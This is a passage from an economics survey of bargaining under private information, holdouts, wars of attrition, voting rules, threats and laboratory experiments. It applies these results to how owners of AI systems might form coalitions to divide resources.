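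The same equation can express a loss as a delay. The best procedure captures 27/32 of the possible gains, and e^(−*rt*) equals 27/32 when *rt* is about 0.17. The loss is therefore the same as if the parties made every worthwhile deal 0.17/*r* years late, which is 3.4 years at a discount rate of 5% a year and two months at 100%.

Under the best procedure, however, the parties either trade immediately or never trade, and they have to be able to walk away from a deal they know is good. In the example with values of 0.4 and 0.6, the written prices reveal both values, so the parties can see that a deal worth 0.2 is available. They would probably go back and make it, but if they had expected to do that, they would have bluffed more at the start.

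Delay can replace the threat to walk away, because someone with little to gain from a deal loses little by waiting. Cramton (1984), in an earlier paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, constructed an equilibrium in which parties who expect larger gains agree sooner than those who expect smaller ones. A seller who waits therefore gives some evidence that she places a high value on what she is selling.

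Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, looked for a rule that works whatever the parties believe about one another. Nobody should ever gain by lying or lose by agreeing, no outsider should supply money, and the date should depend only on the total surplus, with no wait when the surplus is as large as it can be. Only one rule meets these and a few other conditions. The parties always choose the option with the largest surplus and divide it equally, but they wait until the fraction of its value that remains has fallen to

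(actual surplus ÷ largest possible surplus)^(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of parties.

If the surplus is half the largest possible size, two parties must wait until half of its value is gone, which takes about 14 years at a discount rate of 5% a year. Three parties must wait until three-quarters is gone, or about 28 years. In the worst case, delay destroys 25% of the largest possible surplus with two parties, 38% with three and 47% with four.

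Schlag and Zapechelnyuk also showed that parties can follow the rule without a mediator by taking turns to make offers. The longer a party waits before making an offer, the less he appears to gain from the deal. Anyone who proposes the deal too early gets none of the surplus, because the others treat him as desperate. This is only one of the possible equilibria, so real bargainers might wait for a longer or shorter time.

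The losses from the three procedures in the case of uniform values can all be converted into time:

| Procedure | Share of possible gains captured | Equivalent delay at 5% a year | Equivalent delay at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only if the values differ by at least 1/4 | 84% | 3.4 years | 2 months |
| Trade only at a fixed price of 1/2 | 75% | 5.8 years | 3.5 months |
| Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule | 50% | 13.9 years | 8 months |

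The share of the surplus that the parties lose does not depend on the discount rate, because if the surplus shrinks twice as fast, a party can demonstrate the same thing by waiting half as long. Cramton likewise found that parties reveal information faster when delay hurts them more. If a rival's growth shrinks the surplus of two owners at a steady rate, it works like a higher discount rate, so they should settle sooner and lose about the same share as they would without the rival. This holds only if the talks can speed up as much as the rival does. Owners who need a year to consult lawyers and shareholders lose more when the surplus shrinks faster.

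### When everybody must agree

Private information makes efficient agreement harder in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that every member of a group must approve. Each member privately knows what a yes is worth to them, which may be negative, and these values are independent of one another. As the group grows, the probability that it goes ahead when doing so is efficient falls to zero. Rafael Rob reached a similar result in 1989.

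For example, suppose a polluting plant would earn 80 for every resident of a town and do each resident harm worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each resident can veto the plant, and only they know whether it would harm them.

If the town has two residents, they can solve the problem. If neither reports harm, each gets 80. If one does, that resident gets 100 and the other gets 60. If both do, the plant stays closed. An unharmed resident who lies gets 100 if her neighbour is unharmed, but nothing if her neighbour is harmed, because the plant stays closed. She gets 50 on average by lying, compared with 70 by telling the truth.

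In a town of ten thousand, the harm would average about 50 per resident, so the plant should almost certainly open. But one resident's report has almost no effect on the decision, so an unharmed resident loses almost nothing by lying. She will claim to be harmed and collect the 100 that harmed residents must get, unless she is offered as much for telling the truth. The plant would therefore have to pay everyone 100, but it earns only 80 per resident. No procedure can give it more than a small chance of opening, and that chance shrinks as the town grows.

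Mailath and Postlewaite also gave an example in which everyone knows that going ahead is efficient, yet the probability of doing so falls to zero as the group grows. Two traders who know that trade is efficient could agree on a price between their values. Members of a large group may know that their total gains exceed their total losses without knowing any division that leaves everyone better off.

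Their conclusion depends on how fast the total cost grows with the size of the group. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie 2021) shows this for a public good that nobody values negatively. A member's report matters only when it tips the decision, and the chance of this shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. The most that any voluntary procedure can collect therefore grows only with that square root. When a group grows from 100 members to 10,000, it can collect about ten times as much. If the cost per member stays the same, the total cost rises a hundredfold, and the probability of providing the good goes to zero as the group keeps growing. If the total cost grows more slowly than the square root, Xi and Xie's procedure comes close to full efficiency, and its designer needs to know only the average value that members place on the good. Hellwig (2003) had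 already shown that the problem disappears in large groups when the total cost is fixed.

So the size of a coalition of AI owners matters less than what it requires of its members. A single research programme or monitoring system may cost about the same for 20 owners as for 200, which is the favourable case. An agreement that requires each owner to hand over computing power or accept limits on what their AI does burdens every new member, so it is much more like the polluting plant.

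Recent papers examine whether the result depends on designers knowing the probabilities or on bargainers reasoning perfectly. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considered a cautious designer who guards against the worst case first, then the next worst, and so on. When a firm chooses a range of products or runs an auction, this caution leads to efficient outcomes. For a public good whose cost per member stays constant, a large group gets the good with appreciable probability only if nearly all its members value it highly. The designer in this model is a profit-seeking firm, so a coalition that only needs to cover its costs might do better. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, found that the two-party theorem still holds for many kinds of bargainers who misjudge what others will do. It can fail for bargainers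 who do not realise they could gain by pretending to have different values.

The assumption that members' values are independent is harder to defend, because new evidence about a danger may change many people's minds in the same direction. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, found that large groups can decide efficiently if their members' private values are correlated. In his solution, residents who report harm get money only if every resident reports it. An unharmed resident thinks this almost impossible, so she has no reason to lie. But a harmed resident would nearly always get nothing, with a tiny chance of an enormous payment. Owners seem unlikely to agree to such terms.

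### Equal shares, subsidies and substitutes

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that the theorem need not apply if the parties already own the asset together. Suppose two partners want the whole asset to go to whichever of them values it more, with a payment to the other. A partner who owns half does not know whether she will be buying or selling. Exaggerating her value helps her if she sells and hurts her if she buys, so she has much less reason to lie than someone who can only sell. In the uniform case, Ausubel and colleagues report, the partners can allocate the asset efficiently provided neither owns more than about 79% of it, but no efficient procedure exists if one partner owns all of it.

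This result bears on two of Christiano's suggestions, the lottery and the equitable division followed by negotiation. Ausubel and colleagues point out that a lottery is inefficient even if the winner may resell the prize, because it creates a single owner. If some participants could use the prize better than others, an equal division is a better starting point for later trades. But equal shares are harder to arrange when one owner brings most of the computing power. The efficient arrangement also still ends with one partner buying out the others, which people with different goals may not want.

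A subsidy also works, but in the uniform case an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6, an amount equal to the entire expected gain from trade. This would raise the parties' gains from trade by about 0.026 over the best unsubsidised procedure, less than a sixth of the subsidy. The money goes to the traders, so it is not wasted, but few outsiders would want to provide it.

Groups can avoid the need for a subsidy if they can compel people to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient procedures that give people reason to tell the truth and need no outside money. As Myerson and Satterthwaite observed, some people who already know their own values would expect to lose from such a procedure and would stay away if they could. But a person who did not yet know her own value might well sign up, because on average the procedure delivers all the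 possible gains. Christiano thought that humans' ignorance of what they want was a handicap in forming coalitions, but here it could be an advantage if people commit before they find out.

Competition also reduces the loss from private information. With *m* sellers and *m* buyers of the same good, the share of the possible gains from trade that is lost falls roughly as 1/*m*², so doubling the number of traders cuts it to about a quarter. A seller who exaggerates their costs risks losing the sale to another seller. Similarly, a coalition that needs any 60 of 99 owners can replace one who asks for too much, but a coalition that needs all 99 cannot.

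### Values that money cannot measure

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that each party values the object at a sum of money, values an extra dollar the same however many they have, and does not mind risk. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the second assumption and found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that sufficiently large risk aversion or wealth effects also make it possible, and that this can happen with realistic figures.

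Ordinary people value a second fortune less than the first, so they may do better than the theorem suggests. The theorem probably applies more closely to owners who want as many galaxies as possible filled with something they value, because each additional galaxy matters as much to them as the one before.

The theorem does not apply directly to values that no amount of money can compensate. This does not make bargaining easier, because the procedures above use payments to reward people for telling the truth. If an agreement covers a single issue and no payment can make up for losing on it, whoever would lose will refuse, and nobody can offer them anything to change their mind.

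Owners who disagree about several issues can trade concessions, as Victoria and the man who gave up meat did. Each side then has private information about how much each issue matters to it. In Tomasik's example, the animal welfarists do not know which animals the deep ecologists value least. An ecologist who claimed to care equally about every species of insect might get a larger share of the wilderness, and the welfarists would have no easy way to check the claim. They could refuse to deal, or wait to see whether the ecologists gave way, but either response would waste part of the gain from trading on their different priorities.

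## Holdouts, wars of attrition and voting rules

Bargaining parties can delay agreement even when they know everything about one another, but usually only if there are more than two of them or they can hurt one another while they negotiate. In the simplest bargaining model, which has neither feature, the parties agree at once.

### Two parties who agree at once

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with whoever refuses a proposal making the next one. Both lose from delay, and each knows how much the other loses.

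Suppose the pie is worth 100, the rounds are a year apart, and each person values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today. Call the proposer's share *x*. If the other person refuses, he will propose next year and get *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* to him today, so he will accept 0.9*x* now. The proposer keeps 100 − 0.9*x*, which must equal *x*, so *x* is about 52.6 and the other person accepts 47.4 in the first round. The proposer can always offer the other person what waiting is worth to him and keep the part of the pie that waiting would have destroyed.

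Impatience affects how the money is divided but not when the two people agree. If the second person values next year's payment at only 80%, the first gets 71 and the second gets 29, and they still agree immediately. If each person instead loses a fixed sum per round, Rubinstein found that a first proposer who loses less per round gets the whole amount. In this model, an owner who suffers more than her partner from a rival's growth should therefore expect worse terms but has no reason to expect a later agreement.

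Delay can return if the parties can affect each other's income while they disagree. Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer showed in 1991 that a union and a firm with no private information can go through a strike before settling. Because the union can choose whether to strike, some possible settlements favour the union and others favour the firm. Neither side will concede early if it expects this to lead to the settlement the other prefers. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let a game between the parties determine what each earns during disagreement, and found that there can be several predicted outcomes instead of Rubinstein's one. Owners of AI who compete for chips and customers while they negotiate are in a similar position.

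In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, two parties each choose how tough to be. Tougher bargaining brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two towards an even split. If a breakdown only postpones the deal, they still split evenly, but with some delay.

### Why nobody wants to sign first

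Adding a third party whose consent is essential creates a different problem. Suppose a developer needs two plots of land for a project worth 100, and neither is useful to her without the other. She buys them one at a time, and each time she and the owner split equally whatever she still stands to gain. When she reaches the second owner, she can't recover what she paid for the first plot, so they split the full 100 and he gets 50. She foresees this when she bargains with the first owner, so they split the 50 she expects to keep, and each ends up with 25.

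Each owner would therefore rather be second. With ten owners, the last still gets 50, the one before him gets 25, and the first gets about 0.1. Flavio Menezes and Rohan Pitchford modelled landowners who choose when to start bargaining with a single buyer, and found that the landowners may delay when the plots are worth more together than apart. Hongbin Cai showed in 2000 that delay can also arise when one party must reach agreement with several others in turn, even when everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

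The developer can reduce the problem by promising payments that are due only once everyone has signed. The last owner can then bargain only over what the earlier contracts leave, so he gains less by going last, though he still has a veto. A joint AI project could copy this arrangement by having no member hand over computing power until all the essential members have signed, but it would get no work done until then.

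### The arithmetic of unanimity

Unanimity is hard to reach even if nobody is trying to be the last to accept. Suppose each party accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty. If the group must start over after any refusal, agreement takes 1.7 rounds on average with ten parties and 13 with fifty. With one round every three months, that is about five months for ten parties and more than three years for fifty.

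The number of rounds depends heavily on whether parties that accept stay committed when others refuse. If they do, and the organiser asks only the refusers again, fifty parties need about two rounds on average instead of 13. But if the organiser wins over a refuser with better terms, everyone who has already signed has a reason to ask for the same. Parties that foresee this will also refuse at first, and the acceptance rate will fall well below 95%.

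Assuming that parties decide independently probably understates how often large groups agree. Parties tend to dislike the same bad proposals and respond to the same alarming news, so they often refuse together. If all fifty parties always made the same choice, the group would accept 95% of the time.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Each of the two landowners can refuse to go first and hope the other gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition, a term from biology, where John Maynard Smith used the idea to explain contests in which animals display until one leaves.

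Suppose each side loses *c* a year while the standoff lasts and gains *G* if the other concedes first. If one side's chance of conceding is *λ* per year, the other side gains *λG* a year on average from waiting and pays *c* for it. If *λG* were larger than *c*, the other side would never concede. If it were smaller, the other side would concede at once. Both sides keep waiting, with some chance of giving in at any moment, only if the two are equal:

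*λ* = *c* ÷ *G*

Each of two identical sides therefore concedes at a rate equal to its cost of waiting divided by what it would gain if the other gave in. If that gain is 10 and waiting costs 1 a year, each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year. The standoff ends when either side gives in, so the combined rate is 0.2 a year and the expected wait is 5 years. The standoff has about a 14% chance of lasting more than 10 years. If waiting costs 5 a year, the expected wait is 1 year.

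Higher costs shorten the wait but do not reduce the waste. In the first case each side pays 1 a year for 5 years on average, and in the second each pays 5 a year for 1 year on average. Either way they spend an average of 10 between them, which is the entire stake. If they tossed a coin on the first day, each would expect to gain 5 and neither would pay for waiting. The coin toss is a small version of the lottery that Christiano proposed, and it has the same weakness because someone has to make the loser accept the result.

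A landowner who concedes takes 25 now, and waiting a year at a discount rate of 5% costs 1.25. Each landowner gains an extra 25 if the other concedes first, so each concedes at a rate of 0.05 a year and the expected wait is 10 years. On average, the delay destroys a third of the project's value. At a discount rate of 100%, the expected wait is six months, but the delay still destroys a third.

Larger groups wait longer if any one member can end the standoff by bearing a cost for everybody, as in Olson's group of four, whose members each hoped that another would pay. With *n* members, a stake of *G* and a cost of *c* a year, the expected wait in years is (*n* − 1)/*n* times *G*/*c*. If *G* is 10 and *c* is 1, the expected wait is 5 years for two members, 7.5 for four and 9.9 for ninety-nine.

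These figures describe an equilibrium in which the two sides behave alike. In other, lopsided equilibria, one side gives in immediately because it is sure that the other never will, so a reputation for stubbornness is valuable. In the formula, each side's rate of conceding depends on the other side's cost, because that rate has to keep the other willing to wait. If one side loses 1 a year and the other loses 5, the first concedes at five times the rate of the second, even though it suffers less.

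### When each side hides how much waiting hurts

The odd result disappears if each side knows only its own cost. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen used this assumption in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) to explain why governments let ruinous deficits continue even when everyone knows taxes must rise. In their model, two groups disagree about who should pay, and the group that gives in bears the larger share of the new taxes. Each group knows how much inflation and disorder hurt it during the delay, but not how much they hurt the other. The group that suffers more gives in first. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other suffers less than it had thought.

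A simple version shows how long this can take. Keep the stake at 10, and suppose each side's yearly cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. A side with cost *c* then does best to wait 10/*c* − 2 years before giving in:

| Yearly cost of waiting | Time before that side gives in |
|---|---|
| 5 | at once |
| 2.5 | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years |

The expected wait is 2 years, the same as if both sides were known to have the average cost of 2.5. But very long waits are much more likely when costs are private, because both sides may happen to have low costs. The chance that the standoff lasts more than 18 years is then 1%, compared with about one in 8,000 when both costs are known to be 2.5.

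Alesina and Drazen found that the standoff lasts longer on average when the loser bears a more unequal share of the taxes, and that the groups settle at once if they share the burden equally. This is a good argument for the equitable division that Christiano suggested, because an owner loses little by conceding to a partner who will get the same share. If equal terms cut the stake in the first example from 10 to 2, the expected wait falls from 5 years to 1. But the owners can also hold out over what counts as equal.

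A rival that takes resources from both sides should make them settle sooner here too, but each side responds only to its own losses. If the rival mostly harms people outside the negotiation, the bargainers have little extra reason to hurry.

### Letting a majority decide

A group can also stop requiring unanimous consent. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by the time and effort needed to reach a decision and the harm the decision may do to those who voted against it. The time and effort rise with the number of people who must agree, and rise very steeply close to unanimity, because each person can then gain by bargaining over their consent. The harm falls as the required majority rises, reaching zero under unanimity, since anyone who would suffer can refuse. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, so it will differ from one kind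 of decision to another.

The earlier example of fifty parties shows how steep the first cost is. Each party again accepts with probability 0.95, and the group starts again after every failure:

| Consents needed out of 50 | Chance that a proposal passes | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 13 |
| 49 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 48 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 45 | 96% | 1.04 |

Letting the coalition form despite just two refusals eliminates most of the delay. It also removes the veto that made refusing profitable, so members would probably refuse less often.

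In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a randomly chosen member of a legislature proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and if a majority rejects the proposal, another member is chosen at random. Suppose there are 99 patient members. Each expects about a ninety-ninth of the money if the proposal fails, so the proposer can buy a vote for that much. She buys 49 votes, keeps about half the money, and gives the other 49 members nothing. The proposal passes immediately. If all 99 had to agree, she would have to offer every member about 1%, so the division would be nearly equal.

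Their model also qualifies the case for majority rule. In it, the size of the sum is fixed and everybody knows what the others will accept, so the members agree immediately under unanimity as well. The voting rule affects how the money is divided but not how long agreement takes. Majority rule saves time only when some members might refuse an offer, whether by mistake, because they have private information, or because they hope for more.

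Getting nothing is also worse for an owner of AI than for a legislator dividing public money. An owner who contributes computing power and is then outvoted loses what she brought, and the majority may use it for a goal she opposes. She could reasonably refuse to join. Buchanan and Tullock proposed requiring near-unanimity when a group chooses its voting rule and allowing smaller majorities afterwards. People find it easier to agree on a rule than on a particular decision if they do not know which future votes they will lose. Owners who already know their goals are unpopular lack that uncertainty. They might still accept majority rule if the agreement guaranteed each member a minimum share, or the right to leave with what she contributed, but the owners would have to negotiate either safeguard before they start.

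### When a proposer would rather pass

When smaller coalitions are allowed, a member may not want to propose any. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) analyses a game in which a member is picked at random each round and either proposes a coalition and a division or passes. The coalition forms if all its proposed members accept. The game then ends, and those outside the coalition get nothing.

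Evdokimov gave conditions that rule out delay when members' strategies do not depend on what happened earlier in the talks. There is no delay if every group that contains a workable coalition is itself workable and adding a member never reduces what a coalition produces. A member tempted to pass can then always add herself to a coalition that somebody else would gladly form. There is also no delay if every member belongs to some coalition that produces nearly as much as the best one. If the best coalition produces 100 and the most patient member values next round's payment at 90% of today's, each member needs a coalition that produces more than 90. This condition is harder to meet when members are more patient.

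In Evdokimov's example of delay, any two of three players can form a coalition. With his figures scaled up, the second and third players produce 100 together, but any coalition that includes the first produces only 40. Each player values next round's payment at 90% of today's. In one equilibrium, the first player always passes on her turn because each of the others expects about 43 from waiting, more than the 40 she could offer. In another, the others expect only about 35 from waiting, and she forms a coalition at once. The group does better with the delay, getting about 95 on average after allowing for the time lost, compared with 80 without it. Delay is impossible once coalitions with the first player produce more than about 43.

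A partner whose goals clash with everyone else's could lower a coalition's total in this way, since the others might have to spend resources monitoring her or on projects that cancel one another out. So the assumption that a new member never reduces the total is least safe when owners want different outcomes. The example also shows that a slow agreement among the right members can be worth more than a quick one that includes a member who lowers the total.

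### Whether everybody eventually joins

In practice, members of a coalition can later enlarge their agreement, cancel it, or sign another. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models this process, using countries that link their carbon markets as the main example. A new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, but in one version of the model a single member can cancel it. An agreement that covers everybody produces the largest total gain, and the signatories of each agreement divide the gain it adds to those from existing agreements.

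Heitzig proved that if the process ever reaches an agreement covering everybody, that agreement lasts. Whether the process always reaches one is still unknown. It does with three players, with any number of players who care little about the future, and when every player prefers every all-inclusive agreement to every partial one. Otherwise, the players might keep signing and cancelling partial agreements forever. A member who expects a stronger starting position later has a reason to refuse the full agreement now, and the members may take turns refusing. Heitzig had built a four-player example of such a cycle, but it fails under his later, stricter definition of rational moves. He showed that no cycle can follow a fixed schedule, so any cycle would have to be random.

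He also measured exactly what the delay costs. If the gap between what everybody would earn together and what they earn now stays constant, then

cost of failure = payoff gap × (1 − *δ*^*T*),

where *T* is the number of rounds before everybody joins and *δ* is the value of a payment next round relative to one today. Suppose the group would earn 100 a year together and earns 80 now, with yearly rounds and *δ* = 0.95. If everybody joins after 10 years, the cost is about 8, which means that the group does as well as if it had earned 92 every year from the start. If they join after 20 years the cost is about 13, and if they never join it is the whole 20. When the gap varies from round to round, each round's gap counts separately, discounted by how far off it is. Heitzig's players have no outside rival, so the formula leaves out any loss in what the full coalition could still earn by the time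 it forms.

Patience makes the full agreement harder to guarantee. With a gap of 20 and yearly rounds, the group loses 1 when a member holds out for one more round. With daily rounds, it loses about 0.003. Heitzig therefore warned that fast automated negotiation tends to make full agreement harder to guarantee. But the group loses as much from a year of daily refusals as from one yearly refusal, so faster rounds do harm only if the parties go through many more of them, and his results don't show whether they would.

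How the members divide the gains also matters. In the basic version they divide the change in this period's payoffs. If they instead divide the change in long-run payoffs, and every agreement is worthwhile for its signatories in those terms, all *n* owners join within *n* − 1 steps, so ten owners need at most nine. Both versions assume that members can make side payments of any size. Heitzig reports that without this assumption, full agreements still last, but much of the argument that they will form no longer holds. This is a serious gap for owners whose goals money cannot satisfy.

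### Threats to destroy the prize

Unlike a holdout, an extortionist threatens to harm the others unless they pay. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000. If Bob cares only about his money, he is better off paying if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press the button. But if he refuses, she gains nothing by pressing it, so her threat works only if she has committed herself to carrying it out.

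Binding oneself in this way is harder than it sounds. The summary *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* recounts the economist's comparison of two drivers. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves still has to make that decision himself, so he must first make himself unable to avoid the collision.

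A victim who pays once may face the same demand again. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, studied an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war when neither side can bind itself. They found that a continuous stream of payments appeases the aggressor better than a single large one, as long as the payments would stop if it attacked. If both parties are risk-neutral, such a peace can hold even if the payments gradually strengthen the aggressor, but it may be impossible if the parties are risk-averse.

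Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which the more cautious side, A, surrenders. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing disaster. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

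B would press, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance only 1.5. So if A passes, it expects 60% of 2, or 1.2. If A presses, it expects 1.8, and if it surrenders, it gets 2 for certain. A therefore surrenders at once, although it would have expected 2.5 if both sides could have promised not to press. Both sides have the same button and the same odds, and A loses only because it cares what happens if B wins. Nobody delays or destroys anything, so counting only late or failed agreements would miss the problem.

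Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view Dai was disputing, replied that once people have solved alignment, the contest is mostly over a fixed stock of long-run resources. Dai answered that competition can itself use up the stock. In his example, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it to compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. Each spends half of what it owns, and both finish with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. Greenblatt doubted that anyone would need to spend so much to win new territory. Dai's more basic point, which does not depend on the physics, is that if one side can credibly risk destroying everything and the other cannot, the second side cannot copy the first's strategy.

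Christiano had listed this among the ways his assumption could fail, with the case of a minority that threatens destruction unless it gets an even split. Suppose the minority holds 1 of 100 points of resources and can destroy everything. Giving in leaves the majority with 50 of its 99 points, so it should do so if it thinks the chance that the minority will act is above about 49%. If the minority asks only for a total of 10 points, leaving the majority 90, a chance of about 9% is enough. The majority could make the same threat in return, but few would believe it, because it would lose 99 points of its own to take 1 from the minority.

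If a majority is known never to pay, the minority has little reason to make the threat, but only a group that already acts together can adopt such a policy. Ninety-nine separate owners would each have to decide whether to give up half of what they own. Each would prefer the others to pay enough to satisfy the minority, so they would fight a war of attrition among themselves over who pays, with the minority setting the deadline.

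## Laboratory experiments on group bargaining

The models of holdouts and wars of attrition assume that people work out their best strategy and follow it. Economists have tested such models by paying people, mostly students, to bargain in a laboratory. The experimenters decide what each outcome is worth to each person, so they know how much the bargainers could have gained and how much of that they missed.

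### From pairs to groups of twenty

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer designed the best-known test of Coase's theorem in 1982. Two students were given a list of seven outcomes, and a coin toss made one of them the controller, who could choose an outcome alone. One outcome paid student A $11 and student B nothing, another paid B $12 and A nothing, and a third paid A $4 and B $10. The third had the largest total, so the theorem predicts that the pair will choose it whoever is the controller. If A is the controller, B can offer her $8 of his $10 to choose it, which leaves her with $12 instead of $11 and him with $2 instead of nothing. According to McAdams's (1998) review of these experiments, 23 of 24 pairs chose the outcome with the largest total.

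The result did not hold when students could not pay each other. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran a very similar experiment without payments in 1985, and the students chose the largest total in none of 12 decisions. A controller in A's position would have given up $7 by choosing it and got nothing back. When payments were allowed, 15 of 17 pairs chose the largest total.

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, extended the design to groups of up to 20 people. Across 445 decisions, the groups chose the largest total 93% of the time. The table sets the largest groups beside the smaller ones from 1982:

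| Who bargained | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|
| Two people who knew all the payoffs | 23 of 24 |
| Two people who each saw only their own payoffs | 19 of 20 |
| Three people who knew all the payoffs | 27 of 29 |
| Three people who saw only their own payoffs, one controller | 19 of 21 |
| Three people who saw only their own payoffs, two controllers | 9 of 15 |
| Groups of ten and twenty (1986) | 98% |

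The weakest result comes from trios with two controllers, either of whom could pull the group down to a lower-numbered outcome. Of these designs, this one is the closest to a group in which several members have a veto and private information. But the result rests on only fifteen trios, and nearly all the 1986 designs, some of which also had joint controllers, reached at least 90%.

The large groups in these experiments did no worse than pairs, although Olson's argument and Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem give reasons to expect that they would. But the experimenters had brought everyone into the room and invited them to bargain, whereas in Dixit and Olson's model the problem arises when people can stay away. McAdams raises a similar objection to Hoffman and Spitzer's claim that neighbours would settle disputes over dog kennels as the subjects did, because real neighbours may never think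 of offering money, and pretending not to want a meeting is a way to bargain hard.

In more than half of 114 bargains in the 1982 experiments, the students also split the money within a dollar of equally, even though the controller could often have insisted on more. An even split saves haggling, but Harrison and McKee found that such generous divisions fell from 9 of 15 bargains to 1 of 9 when the gain from agreeing rose from $1 to $2.

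Groups have more difficulty bargaining when the core is empty, meaning that under any division, some members could do better by leaving. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* compares games with and without a stable division, and reports that whether one exists is an important determinant of how people bargain. As predicted, the results were worst when there was no stable division and the initial rights were also unclear. Unclear rights alone may do little harm, since *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

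### Bargaining by text

Hoffman and Spitzer's students talked face to face. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the two-person experiment with 192 students, half of whom bargained through a chat window. Each student made ten decisions and was paid for two of them, chosen at random. Pairs who met in person reached the efficient outcome 90% of the time, compared with 67% for pairs who typed. With practice, the pairs who met came close to 100%, while those who typed levelled off at about 80%. Controllers who typed were much more likely to turn down the other person's proposals and take the best outcome they could get alone.

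Backstrom and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment on forming coalitions by Daniel Diermeier and others, in which 70% of the groups that met in person reached an efficient result, compared with 11% of those that used computers. Other researchers have found no such loss, including Rachel Croson in negotiations where both sides could gain and Olivier Bochet and colleagues in games about contributing to a shared fund. Communicating by text seems to do the most harm when one party can leave with much of the money, as is the case among owners with unequal resources.

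### Talking past the theoretical limit

The theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite limits what a buyer and a seller with private values can achieve under any procedure. In *The sealed-bid mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments, most of them with the written-price game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. The theory allows many equilibria in this game, some far less efficient than others. The players captured a large portion of the possible gains, and their written prices broadly followed the linear equilibrium, the most efficient in theory. McAdams reports that players who bargained face to face did better still.

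In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let people talk before they wrote down their prices. These players did better than any equilibrium of the game without talk allows, especially when they met face to face, by agreeing on a single price that reflected both values. For example, if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, both can write 50 and trade. In the linear equilibrium described earlier, this pair would not trade.

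This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns people who bluff whenever it pays. The buyer could have claimed the object was worth only 50 to him and got a price of 45. Evidently many players didn't take full advantage of such chances. Saran showed in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* that even a small proportion of people who always state their true value can reconcile the theory with the experiments.

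Relying on bargainers to report their values honestly would be risky when the stakes are high, and they do so inconsistently even in the laboratory. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) added a bonus for reaching a deal that was large enough to make stating one's true value the best strategy, whatever the other player did. Players still shaded their prices. An outsider who subsidised a deal between AI owners to make them honest might therefore pay the subsidy without getting honest reports.

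A lottery may also fail to make agreement more likely. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Zhang studied people who privately knew how much they valued a shared project that needed a minimum total contribution. A randomly chosen member proposed how to divide the cost, and the others could only accept or refuse. People revealed their values more truthfully under this rule, as theory predicts, but they did not agree significantly more often. Christiano's lottery would go further, because the losers could not refuse.

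### Holdouts and the contracts that discourage them

Laboratory studies of holdouts usually simulate land purchases, in which one player needs to buy several plots and the other players own them. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) compared six versions, varying the bargaining rules, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Owners held out in all of them, and on average they earned more by doing so. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. In the longer games, players eventually completed nearly all the exchanges, so those games were more efficient than a single take-it-or-leave-it round, even after allowing for the cost of the extra rounds.

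*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports that buyers in earlier studies failed to get the land 9.8% of the time on average, with failure rates ranging from 0% to 59.4% depending on the experiment. Buyers also earn less as the number of owners they need rises from one to four.

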